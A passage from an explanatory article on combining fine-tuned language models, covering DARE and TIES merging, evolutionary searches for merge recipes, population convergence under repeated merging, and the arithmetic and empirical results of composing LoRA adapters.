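A model can tolerate such rough treatment because each unit adds up the effects of many weights, and the random errors partly cancel. If a unit receives inputs xⱼ through weights with changes δⱼ, DARE leaves its expected total the same and adds a random error with variance

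p/(1 − p) × Σ(δⱼxⱼ)²

The factor p/(1 − p) is 9 when DARE drops 90 per cent of the changes and 99 when it drops 99 per cent. The error also grows with the size of the changes, so DARE should fail when the drop rate is too high or the fine-tuning has moved the weights too far.

Yu and colleagues observed both failures. Dropping 90 per cent of the changes did little harm to most of their models, but when they dropped 99 per cent, only the largest version of the mathematics model WizardMath, with 70 billion weights, still worked. WizardCoder, a programming model, comes from Code Llama, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping just 10 per cent of the differences from Llama 2 cut WizardCoder's score on a programming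 test from 63.4 per cent to zero.

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for DARE's success, arguing that random dropping is enough to preserve performance but isn't necessary. A fixed rule that shrinks some changes and enlarges others can also work, as long as it doesn't systematically favour changes that push the loss in one direction.

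In merging, DARE is meant to avoid collisions. At p = 0.9, two parents both keep a change to the same weight only 1 per cent of the time. However, DARE does not undo dilution. Applying it to the three parents in the worked example before averaging them equally gives a merged change of 2 with probability 0.09, −0.33 with probability 0.09, 1.67 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.17, the same as the plain mean.

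### How much the refinements help

Yu and colleagues also compared the methods on three 13-billion-weight fine-tunes of Llama 2: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics and a version of Code Alpaca for programming. The scores, in per cent, provide a useful independent test of TIES.

| Model | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
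|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 67.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| WizardMath | – | 64.2 | – |
| Code Alpaca | – | – | 23.8 |
| WizardLM + WizardMath, task arithmetic | 67.0 | 66.3 | 28.7 |
| WizardLM + WizardMath, TIES | 68.6 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| WizardLM + Code Alpaca, task arithmetic | 68.1 | – | 31.7 |
| WizardLM + Code Alpaca, TIES | 63.6 | – | 0.0 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| All three, TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
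| All three, DARE then TIES | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

No method was best in every case. TIES lost most of the mathematical ability in one pair and all of the programming ability in another, while simple addition kept both skills. The comparison is slightly unfair to TIES, because Yu and colleagues kept at least half of each task vector, while its designers recommend keeping a fifth. DARE often helped these large models, but on two older and much smaller language models, it changed the average score of each of five merging methods by less than one point.

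More recent tests give little reason to expect much from the refinements. Gilestro found no difference between TIES and a plain average when merging three adapters on a small language model. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reran plain task arithmetic on six CLIP and T5 models as a baseline for its own method. The merges kept 77 to 91 per cent of the specialists' accuracy, so the 91.2 per cent that Ilharco and colleagues reported is near the top of what a developer should expect.

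### Is this particulate inheritance?

In the worked example, TIES keeps one parent's change to a weight in full and discards the other's, much as a child inherits one of two alleles. For individual weights, this is closer to Mendel's inheritance of discrete units than to the blending Jenkin assumed, except that TIES averages changes that agree in sign. But weights are not genes, and a merged model that inherits these changes in full may not inherit complete traits.

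DARE provides the best evidence of how a skill is distributed across a model's weights. If a model keeps a skill after losing a random 90 per cent of its changes, the skill must be spread over many weights, with considerable redundancy, and cannot depend on a few particular ones. Human height similarly depends on thousands of genetic variants with small effects. A child inherits each variant whole or not at all, yet the children of a tall and a short parent tend to be of middling height. TIES could also produce a child with an intermediate level of skill. If it keeps one parent's changes at 60 per cent of the weights that matter for a skill, the child gets those changes at full size and none of the others, so the skill may be weaker than in that parent.

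Choosing weight by weight can also separate changes that only work together. Take again a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The base has weights 2 and 2, so it multiplies by 4. Parent A has weights 4 and 1, so it also multiplies by 4, and parent B has weights 2 and 4, so it multiplies by 8. With no trimming and λ = 1, TIES takes the first weight from A, the only parent to have changed it. For the second, B's +2 outweighs A's −1. The child therefore has weights 4 and 4 and multiplies by 16. It inherited A's increase without the decrease that had offset it, which is the damage that recombination does under epistasis. Chromosomes limit this damage by passing on long stretches of neighbouring genes together, but TIES treats every weight separately.

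There is some evidence that larger parts do pass through a merge. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) compared models' features, the numbers that their layers compute for a given input. In the later layers, the features of a model with two task vectors were close to the sum of the features of two models with one vector each, so both parents' contributions are still present in the merged model. The paper does not explain why adding features produces a model that can do both tasks, so behavioural tests are still needed to show whether a trait has passed intact.

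### Merged specialists that beat their parents

Gilestro ran such tests on specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each specialist was an adapter on a frozen base model from the Qwen2.5 series, and he merged the adapters. He scored every model on all three types of task and repeated the training with different random seeds.

On easy tasks, the merges scored 0.65 and the best specialist 0.59 with a base of half a billion weights, averaged over five seeds. With a base of 7 billion weights, the merge averaged 0.87 against 0.81 over three seeds and won in every one. With SmolLM2, an unrelated base, it scored 0.66 against 0.61 and again won in every seed. At the smallest size, the lead was statistically significant for TIES (p = 0.006) but not for the plain average (p = 0.09), which won in four of five seeds.

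These scores cover all three families, so a merge can beat every parent overall without matching any of them at its speciality. Suppose each specialist scores 0.9 on its own family and 0.4 on the other two, for an average of 0.57. A merge that scores 0.7 on every family has a higher average than all three. Much of the lead of Gilestro's merges came from breadth, and at the smallest size they were the only models competent in every family. This is still a fair counterpart to the Fisher–Muller effect, in which an offspring outcompetes its parents by combining advantages they held separately.

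Beating a specialist at its own task is a stricter test. Yu and colleagues' merge of WizardLM and WizardMath scored 66.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against WizardMath's 64.2. The benchmark has about 1,300 questions, so the difference is about 28 correct answers and could be due to chance.

### Routing and headroom

The alternative to merging is routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. This avoids shrinking the specialists' weight changes or letting them interfere with each other. Gilestro compared the two approaches on deliberately hard versions of his tasks. With the 7-billion-weight base, the plain average scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, although the average did better on its weakest family. Routing scored 0.50 and beat the average in all three seeds. With SmolLM2, routing scored 0.33 and the average scored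 0.17, below the best specialist in every seed.

Routing had no advantage over averaging on the easy tasks at 7 billion weights, because the averaged adapter already scored perfectly on two of the three task families. The base model could do much of this work without any adapter, so weakening each adapter by averaging barely lowered the scores.

Gilestro explains the pattern with what he calls headroom, the difference between the averaged model's score and the score the specialists would reach together if every question went to the right one. On his account, routing is worth using over averaging only when headroom is large. This explanation is nearly circular, because every question in his experiments did go to the right specialist, which makes routing's lead over averaging almost the same number as the headroom. He also notes that nobody has tested whether the gain from routing grows in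 proportion to headroom.

On Gilestro's account, headroom should be large when the base model is weak at the tasks or the tasks are hard, because the specialists' changes then carry most of the skill and dilution can destroy more of it. The gap between the specialists and the TIES merge in Yadav and colleagues' results provides a rough check. For CLIP, the gap was 17 points with ViT-B/32 and 8 with ViT-L/14, and Ilharco and colleagues had found ViT-B/32 much weaker on the same eight tasks before fine-tuning. For T5, the gap was 9 points with T5-base and 12 with T5-large. T5-large was the weaker of the two without fine-tuning, at least on six other tasks that Yadav and colleagues tried. In both pairs, the weaker starting model had the larger gap, as Gilestro's account implies, even though in the T5 pair it was the bigger model. This suggests that the base model's skill matters more than its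 size, though two pairs are not much evidence.

A developer can measure headroom by testing the average and each specialist on held-out questions before deciding whether to build a router. The result is an upper limit on the gain, because a real router will sometimes choose the wrong specialist. A router also requires storing every specialist, although with adapters this means one base and several small files. Crisostomi describes a compromise that selects the relevant parts of the parents' task vectors for each input.

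Routing preserves traits better than merging does, but it produces no offspring. The specialist models stay unchanged, and no single set of weights contains all their skills for a later model to inherit.

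## Choosing merges by selection over generations

Merging, unlike routing, can produce hundreds of offspring. A developer who doesn't know which parents to mix, or in what proportions, can make many merges, score each one on a set of questions and build the next batch from the best. Evolutionary algorithms automate this process.

Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Mergenetic*, present a software library that applies such algorithms to merging. The loop runs roughly as follows:

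1. Initial population. The program creates a set of candidates at random.
2. Scoring. It builds the merged model for each candidate and measures how well the model answers the chosen questions.
3. Choice of parents. It picks candidates to reproduce, favouring high scores.
4. Crossover and mutation. It combines the chosen candidates into new ones and alters these slightly at random.
5. Survival. The new candidates take the place of weaker ones, and the program returns to step 2 until it has run a set number of generations.

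At the end, the program tests the best candidates on questions that played no part in the search.

In this library, a candidate is a recipe, meaning a short list of numbers such as each parent's share. Each generation produces new recipes from earlier ones but applies them to the same original models, so a merge from the fiftieth generation has the same parents as a merge from the first. The search is like repeating a single cross in different proportions until one of the offspring turns out well. Other researchers let merged models become parents, so gains from one merge can pass into the next.

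### Searching for one recipe

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at the Tokyo company Sakana AI looked for a merging recipe that would combine skill in Japanese with skill in mathematics. They started from three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which are good at mathematics in English. They merged these using DARE and TIES, with two adjustable numbers for each parent, the fraction of its weight changes to keep and the factor by which to multiply them.

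They set these six numbers with an algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws recipes from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the resulting models, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best recipes and stretches it in the directions that brought improvement. The team's formula gives 4 + ⌊3 ln 6⌋ = 9 recipes per generation, so their 1,000 trials amount to about 111 generations.

An answer to a mathematics question counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The last column of the table gives the average score on nine tests of Japanese.

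| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merge of all three, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Merge of all three, evolved recipe | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer path through Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved layer path through the evolved merge and Shisa Gamma | 55.2 | 66.2 |

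The evolved merge scored 17 points higher than the same merging method did with standard settings. In the evolved recipe, the parents' multipliers add up to nearly 2, so the child inherits larger changes than it would from an average. The recipe also keeps an unusually large fraction of Shisa Gamma's changes. That model had been further pretrained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese, and DARE works poorly when training has moved the weights that far.

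WizardMath answers 83.2 per cent of the questions correctly in an English version of the test, so weak mathematics alone cannot explain its 18.4 per cent in Japanese. Much of the child's gain may come from being able to use WizardMath's existing mathematical ability to understand and answer questions in Japanese. The child still combines abilities that no single parent had, as the Fisher–Muller effect requires.

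Picking the best of 1,000 candidates partly rewards luck, so the winner's score on the search questions is too high. Akiba and colleagues measured the 52.0 on 250 other questions. They took both sets from the test half of the same collection, because the mathematics models had trained on the other half and would have scored misleadingly well on it. This separation looks sound for the recipe search. The layer-path results are slightly inflated, since the team tried the parents in every order and reported the best score. The lead of 55.2 over 52.0 is a difference of eight questions.

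The general Japanese score needs a correction too, because one of its nine tests is a version of the same mathematics test and accounts for about half of the child's lead over Shisa Gamma.

The team also tried fine-tuning each parent on the 1,069 search questions. The best resulting model scored 43.2 per cent in mathematics, and its general Japanese score fell from 60.1 to 55.9. With so little data, selecting among merges worked better than training, though a developer with many more examples might find the opposite.

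Akiba and colleagues chose the three parents by hand. The search still worked fairly well when they added up to four models for other languages or biomedicine, with scores between 46.8 and 48.4, compared with 50.0 without the additions. With eight added, the score fell to 40.8, so the algorithm did not completely filter out useless parents.

Minut and colleagues, a separate group, repeated the experiment with one Japanese and one mathematical parent, using only 100 questions for the search. They report that the child's accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent higher than either parent's.

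### Paths through whole layers

For the layer paths in the table, Akiba and colleagues kept every layer as it was, without averaging, and searched for the order in which the data should pass through the layers. A path might go from the eighth layer of one model to the twentieth of another. Two models with 32 layers each allow about 10^109 possible paths of 60 steps. To make the search manageable, the team listed all 64 layers in order three times over and let the algorithm switch each of the 192 positions on or off. This leaves 2^192 possibilities, or about 6 × 10^57.

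A layer placed after one it was not trained with receives numbers in a range it did not train on, so the algorithm also evolved a scaling factor for each such junction. In a version of the experiment with 13-billion-weight models, removing these factors lowered the mathematics score from 34.0 to 26.4. The score also depended on which parent's layers came first. It was 23.2 with the mathematics model's layers first and 12.8 with the Japanese model's.

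This is the most particulate inheritance of any merging method so far, because a child receives each layer whole or not at all. It is also the clearest case of epistasis, because a layer's usefulness depends on which layers come before it. One evolved path skipped the thirtieth layer of the mathematics parent on its first pass. Deleting only that layer from the parent raised its score on the Japanese test from 8 to 10 per cent, so part of the apparent benefit of crossing came from removing a harmful layer.

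### Why repeated merging stalls

Hu and colleagues bred a simple population of Mistral models from three founders, and some of the merged models became parents themselves. After each round of merging, they kept the three best models from any generation and merged every pair. The highest average score, 68.72, came from model-2-1 in the second generation, and no merge in the next two generations beat it.

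By then the candidates had become nearly identical. Their kinship, which Hu and colleagues measure as a correlation with a maximum of 1, had risen from close to 0 for the founders to between 0.94 and 0.98 for the fourth-generation parents.

Averaging makes this convergence hard to avoid. Suppose that models pair at random and each child is the equal average of its parents. For any single weight, the average of two independent draws has half the variance of one draw:

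variance among children = ¼(V + V) = V/2

Each generation therefore halves the variation among the models, as each of Jenkin's crosses halved a trait. Selecting the same few top models each time, as Hu and colleagues did, can make the models converge faster.

To fix this, they added one more merge to each generation, between the best model and the least related of the previous generation's good models. In the third generation, a merge between parents with a kinship of 0.24 scored 69.06, and by the fifth the best score was 69.13.

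The improvement over 68.72 is tiny. On a test of about 1,300 questions, chance alone can move a score of 75 per cent by a point or so. Hu and colleagues also selected models on the same benchmarks they reported. Merging randomly chosen models had already reached 68.55. In a family based on Llama 2, the extra merges raised the best score only from 53.2 to 53.4. With a different set of Mistral models and a programming test instead of a common-sense test, they raised it from 47.34 to 48.47. The best score improved in all three cases, but none of these results is strong.

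Pedigrees from Hugging Face give better evidence of the stall itself. Hu and colleagues traced one highly ranked model back through 14 merges. The kinship of the parents rose from 0.82 in the first merge to 0.98 in the last, and the final six merges together added only 0.57 points. Across a sample of such merges, lower kinship went with larger changes in score (correlation −0.59, p = 0.02). The link between lower kinship and improvement was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.50, p = 0.06), so merging with a less related model may change the score more without improving it.

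### Is it inbreeding?

Hu and colleagues' comparison with inbreeding fails in one respect. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a working copy can mask a harmful recessive variant. Relatives tend to carry the same masked variants, and a child that inherits two copies of one is harmed. A model has only one set of weights, so it has no masked variants to pass on. Merging two nearly identical models produces a model that is nearly identical to both and no worse than either.

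The scores support this. In the greedy run, merges between parents with a kinship above 0.9 scored from 0.19 points below their parents' mean to 2.16 points above it. The largest gain came from merging a child model with its own parent. The worst results, almost four points below the parents' mean, came from parents with kinships of 0.57 and 0.58.

Selection uses up variation among models, as it does among livestock. A breeder who selects hard in a small herd eventually finds that the best animals no longer differ in any useful way, and progress stops even if every animal is healthy. The remedy for both herds and models is to bring in a partner from outside or keep the population from becoming uniform.

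### Competition and mate choice

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), also from Sakana AI, presents an algorithm for keeping a population of models varied. The algorithm, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), maintains an archive of models, merges two at a time and adds the child if it outperforms the worst model in the archive.

For each merge, the algorithm lays out all the weights in a row, picks a random split point and a random share w, and mixes parents A and B in proportions w and 1 − w before the split and 1 − w and w after it. With w = 0.9 and a split a third of the way along, the child is 90 per cent parent A for the first third and 90 per cent parent B for the rest. When that child reproduces, the next split will probably fall elsewhere, so over generations the population can build up blocks with many different proportions. Sakana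 AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, a summary for general readers, compares this to swapping stretches of DNA of varying length instead of whole chromosomes. Unlike TIES, this method mostly keeps neighbouring weights together.

Competition comes from rationing the reward for each training example:

fitness of model θ = Σⱼ cⱼ × s(xⱼ, θ) / zⱼ

Here s(xⱼ, θ) is the model's score on example j, zⱼ is the sum of all the archived models' scores on it, and cⱼ is the total reward available for it, which is 1 for questions with right and wrong answers. If all 20 models in an archive answer a question correctly, each earns 1/20. A model that answers ten such questions earns 0.5, while a model that answers only one question correctly earns 1 if no other model gets it right. Rare abilities therefore stay in the archive even when the models that have them are poor overall.

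The rule for choosing mates rewards complementary strengths. The algorithm picks parent A by its fitness and then favours a partner B with a high value of

attraction = Σⱼ (cⱼ / zⱼ) × max(s(xⱼ, B) − s(xⱼ, A), 0)

In an example with ten equally contested questions, model A answers the first six. One possible partner answers the first seven, and another answers only the last four. The weaker partner is four times as attractive because it can supply four answers that A lacks, while the stronger one can supply only one.

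Abrantes and colleagues first tried M2N2 on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights. An ordinary genetic algorithm with crossover improved faster at first than the same algorithm without it, but settled on a worse solution because crossover had used up the variety in the population. M2N2 kept its variety and ended well ahead of the other merging methods. So recombination sped up adaptation only briefly unless something preserved or restored variety.

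They then merged two 7-billion-parameter language models, one for mathematics and one for shopping on websites as an agent. Each search method had 1,000 evaluations, and the scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Shopping parent | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
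| M2N2 without attraction | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| CMA-ES, one share per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

Abrantes and colleagues describe both attraction and split points as crucial here. The evidence is stronger for split points, which raised the average score by about 2.3 points. Removing attraction lowered it by 0.45 points, which is less than the averages varied between runs. Choosing mates by attraction did help when they merged two pretrained digit classifiers, so the idea may still be sound, but its benefit for language models is unproven.

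The child model kept 98 per cent of the shopping parent's score and 54 per cent of the mathematics parent's. Its average score is higher than either parent's because it covers both skills, as with Gilestro's merged specialists.

### Where new variation comes from

The language-model experiments with M2N2 left out mutation, because random changes to the weights of a large network don't work well. Without mutation, the population can only recombine the weights of the initial models.

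*Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pruning as a mutation. The method sets some of each model's weights to zero, pairs the models at random, and merges each pair so that each parent's weights replace zeros in the other. Models with more zeros also score higher, so selection trades accuracy against sparsity. A merge of a mathematical and a multilingual fine-tune of Llama 3.2 averaged 48.4 per cent on two tests, compared with 47.2 for another evolutionary search and 46.4 for plain averaging. All of the gain over plain averaging came from mathematics. The multilingual score fell from 18.5 to 17.0, though on 1,000 questions that could be chance.

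Pruning is an odd source of novelty because it removes what a model has learned. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) use a subtler mutation in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. They split each weight matrix into components ranked by importance and randomly strengthen or weaken the most important ones, which keeps most of the matrix's structure. Their method performed modestly worse without mutation.

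### Goals that change with the models

A fixed set of questions can stop guiding selection. Once every candidate passes a question it no longer separates good models from bad, and a question that none can answer is equally useless. Dai and colleagues, another Sakana AI team, therefore evolve the questions alongside the models. Their crossover is a weighted average of two parents' task vectors:

θ_child = θ_base + [ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂)]τ₁ + [ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂)]τ₂

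The algorithm draws ω₁ and ω₂ at random from the same bell curve and divides each by their sum. The resulting shares add up to 1, so the child lies on the line between its parents as long as both draws are positive. The algorithm then mutates the child.

Every few generations, a larger language model writes new tasks based on old ones. It makes a task harder if most of the population passes it and easier if most fail, or writes a variation on it. The program discards tasks that closely resemble earlier ones and tasks that no model can solve. To decide which models survive, the program records which tasks each one passes, keeps the best, and then favours models that pass different tasks from better models.

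The method produces a team of models, which Dai and colleagues judge mainly by coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one member answers correctly. The table compares teams of eight with three alternatives, averaged over four base models. The last column shows the results when a single answer is selected from the team's eight.

| Compared with | Difference in coverage (%) | Difference with one final answer (%) |
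|---|---|---|
| One general model from the same family, asked eight times | +2.04 | +1.05 |
| One much larger model from the same family, asked once | +10.19 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, asked once | +2.99 | −7.17 |

The first row is the fair comparison, because eight attempts will cover more questions than one, and the advantage there is small. For one of the four base models, the team did slightly worse than the general model questioned repeatedly. A user also needs a single answer, and choosing it from the eight loses most of the benefit.

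A separate comparison suggests that changing the goals helps: coverage by teams of eight was 3.62 per cent higher with evolving tasks than with a static set. Evolving tasks also beat two earlier methods that selected models on benchmark-specific data, with coverage of 69.0 per cent against 66.5 and 65.4. Selecting directly for a test thus produced less varied teams than selecting for a changing range of tasks. New tasks can reveal and preserve useful differences, but they don't supply knowledge that no founder had. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the founders' skills largely limit what the offspring can do, and the founders must share a base model.

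### What selection can screen out

Dai and colleagues discard bad merges with what they call a gibberish filter. A language model checks each new model's answers to three random tasks, and the filter removes incoherent models from the population regardless of their other scores. Without the filter, coverage fell by 2.46 points for teams of three and by 1.18 points for teams of eight.

Three answers are enough to catch a model that always produces nonsense. A fault that appears in a fraction f of answers shows up at least once in n answers with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1 per cent, three answers reveal the fault only 3 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The test must also include questions that trigger the fault.

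Scoring a trait does not always protect it either. When the score is an average, a gain in one trait can offset a loss in another, which is how M2N2's best child could lose almost half of its parent's mathematics performance and still rank first. A minimum standard like the gibberish filter prevents this, as does keeping several scores separate, a method the library by Minut and colleagues offers.

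Traits that are not scored during selection may persist or disappear. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators and selected the merges only on Japanese captions, but the resulting model could also understand English. Three of the four parents had trained mainly on English, which probably helped preserve that ability.

Selection can also favour a trait by accident. Dai and colleagues cut off answers at 512 tokens during evolution, and the surviving models appear to have become more concise. Selection could similarly remove caution if a benchmark includes harmless questions that a cautious parent declines to answer. Merges that have lost the parent's caution will score higher, so the trait will disappear faster than it would through dilution alone. A later section gives results for tests that also include requests a model should refuse.

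## Low-rank adapters as transferable parts

Merging produces a complete new model, even when the developer wanted only one skill from someone else's work. Developers can instead share a low-rank adapter, which is much smaller because it stores only the change that fine-tuning makes to a model.

### How a small file changes a large matrix

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x by several large grids of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W₀ independently. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that a new task requires a much simpler change, and restricted it to the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

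W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. Multiplying the input by W gives the layer's output:

h = W₀x + (α/r)B(Ax)

Matrix A condenses the input into r numbers, and matrix B turns those numbers into an adjustment to the whole output. At rank 1, the adapter can respond to only one pattern in the input and can move the output in only one direction. A higher rank allows more patterns and more directions. The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment, and dividing by r reduces how much a developer has to retune after changing the rank. Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so the adapter has no effect. Training changes only A and B.

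A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it stores 65,536 numbers in each of A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is about 0.8 per cent as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula: the adapter stores r(d + k) numbers, while the matrix has d × k. For a given rank, the saving therefore grows with the size of the matrix.

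Developers often save more space by adapting only some of a model's matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This cut the file for each specialised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

The restriction did little to reduce performance on the tasks tested. An adapter with 0.3 million weights on the language model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 on eight language tests, compared with a previously published 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million weights. But these tests mostly rely on abilities the base model already has, such as recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing, so they don't show that so small a change could teach a model an unfamiliar language.

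### Attaching, serving and folding in

The simplest way to use an adapter is to load it alongside the base model and add its adjustment each time the model runs. The base weights never change, so removing the adapter restores the original model.

A company can also keep many adapters beside one base model and select among them for each request. Different users then get different specialized models from the same machine, though computing the adapter separately makes each answer slightly slower. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), the base model chooses an adapter much as it would choose a tool. For complex requests, it uses several in turn. The text it writes combines their contributions, but their weights stay separate.

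The third option is to fold the adapter in, by computing W once and saving it in place of W₀. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the model runs as fast as the base. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it and add another. But if the developer publishes only the folded weights, the result looks like any other fine-tune, and models built from it start with the adapter's change. The change is then an ordinary task vector, and all the merging methods from earlier sections apply to it.

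### Two ways to average two adapters

Suppose that a developer wants an equal mixture of two adapters with the same rank and scaling. The scaling factor doesn't affect the argument, so it can be left out. Averaging the two updates gives

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

It may seem equivalent to average the two B matrices, average the two A matrices and multiply the results. However, that gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

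The two intended updates now have a quarter of their original strength instead of half. The other two products are cross terms, which neither adapter contained. In B₁A₂, the patterns that the second adapter detects trigger the responses that the first adapter learned. If one adapter detects French and the other responds to legal questions with citations, a cross term might add citations to French text.

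Subtracting the second result from the first leaves ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂). This is the same error as in the two-weight network from the start of the discussion of averaging, with matrices in place of single weights. The error is zero when the adapters have the same A or the same B, but independently trained adapters usually share neither.

The cross terms also depend on arbitrary details of how the files store the adapters. Reversing the sign of every number in both A and B leaves their product unchanged, so the original and reversed files change a model identically. Averaging the two files' updates returns the same update, but averaging their A and B matrices separately returns zero. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that the choice between equivalent ways of storing an adapter matters only once adapters interact.

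Adding the updates themselves avoids these problems, but the sum may need twice the rank. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ above A₂ gives the exact sum:

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = [B₁ B₂] [A₁; A₂]

Two rank-16 adapters can be added exactly by joining them into one adapter whose B has 32 columns and whose A has 32 rows. A smaller adapter can't always represent the sum. For example, if one rank-1 adapter changes only the top-left weight of a two-by-two matrix and another changes only the bottom-right, their sum has rank 2, so no single rank-1 adapter can reproduce it. The sum of two rank-16 adapters has a rank below 32 only if they overlap in the input or output directions they use. Keeping the result at rank 16 therefore generally requires an approximation. Adding the sum to the base weights requires none, because the full matrix can hold a change of any rank.

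A merge can be algebraically correct and still harm performance. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four sound public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength. The GSM8K mathematics score fell from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent, and the HumanEval programming score from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent. Halving the updates brought mathematics back to 70.5 and programming to 56.1. None of the adapters they tested alone had clearly improved the mathematics score, so the merge could realistically do no better than avoid harm there.

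### Composing adapters for new tasks

The obvious hope for a library of adapters is that some mixture of them will suit a task for which nobody has trained one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, built an early system for this. They trained adapters for nearly 200 tasks on the language model FLAN-T5-large and drew 20 at random for each experiment. For a new task, the system had five worked examples and looked for the coefficients w that gave the lowest loss on them, using the same CMA-ES algorithm that later evolved the Japanese mathematics merge. In the notation used here, the combined adapter is

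(w₁B₁ + … + w_NB_N)(w₁A₁ + … + w_NA_N)

LoraHub thus adds the adapters' factors before multiplying them, which produces cross terms between different adapters. It also multiplies each adapter's own update by w², the square of its coefficient. A coefficient of −0.5 therefore adds exactly as much of that update as 0.5 does, so LoraHub cannot subtract a skill the way task arithmetic can. The search can still work because it tests the whole combination and may find coefficients whose cross terms do no harm or even help.

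On 27 difficult tasks, the base model averaged 27.0 per cent, the best single adapter 31.7 and LoraHub 34.7. Putting the five examples in the prompt scored 37.3 but made each prompt about five times as long, and training a new adapter on them scored 37.7. About 70 per cent of LoraHub's gain over the base model came from three tasks, on which the base model had scored 0, 0 and 6.7 per cent. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far higher, so the base model was probably answering in the wrong format, and the adapters may have corrected the format more than they supplied new reasoning.

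According to *SCALE-LoRA* (2026), a later system called iLoRAComp picks and weights adapters for each input instead of each task, and its developers report better results than LoraHub on 16 of the 27 tasks.

The researchers in these experiments trained their own adapter libraries. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the idea on 958 adapters posted by the public for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 62 target tasks with 100 examples each. The paper's own method avoids cross terms by adding the updates rather than the factors, and it learns separate coefficients for different parts of the network.

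The base model's accuracy averaged 46.7 per cent. A new adapter trained on the same 100 examples averaged 65.7, the score that any method that reuses old adapters has to beat. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in per cent, when it merged only 30 public adapters and when it could also use the new one.

| Method | Public adapters only | With the new adapter available |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 49.6 | 53.6 |
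| LoraHub | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2 | 67.5 |

Recycling public adapters clearly improved on the base model, but without the new adapter, neither LoraHub nor the new method did better than training one. With the new adapter included, the score was 67.5. When Liu and colleagues kept the new adapter but replaced the public ones with random numbers of similar size, the score was 67.2. Almost none of the gain over 65.7 can therefore have come from what the public adapters had learned. They suggest that the extra coefficients act as a kind of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its few examples too closely, though the standard techniques they tried did not produce the same gain.

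Transfer was useful when the library contained adapters trained on closely related tasks. Liu and colleagues merged the new adapter with others that they had trained on the remaining target tasks, and these helped more than the public ones. As they removed the most relevant adapters, the benefit shrank until the result was nearly the same as with random numbers. A large public collection therefore offers a given developer less usable variation than its size suggests, at least with current selection methods.

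Some combinations fail even when both adapters are relevant. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where the spouses lived, using invented facts for both. They then asked where a person's spouse lived. Models that combined the two adapters by averaging or routing answered fewer than 10 per cent of these questions correctly, even when prompted to reason step by step. The larger models did much better when the library also included an adapter trained on the two-step question.

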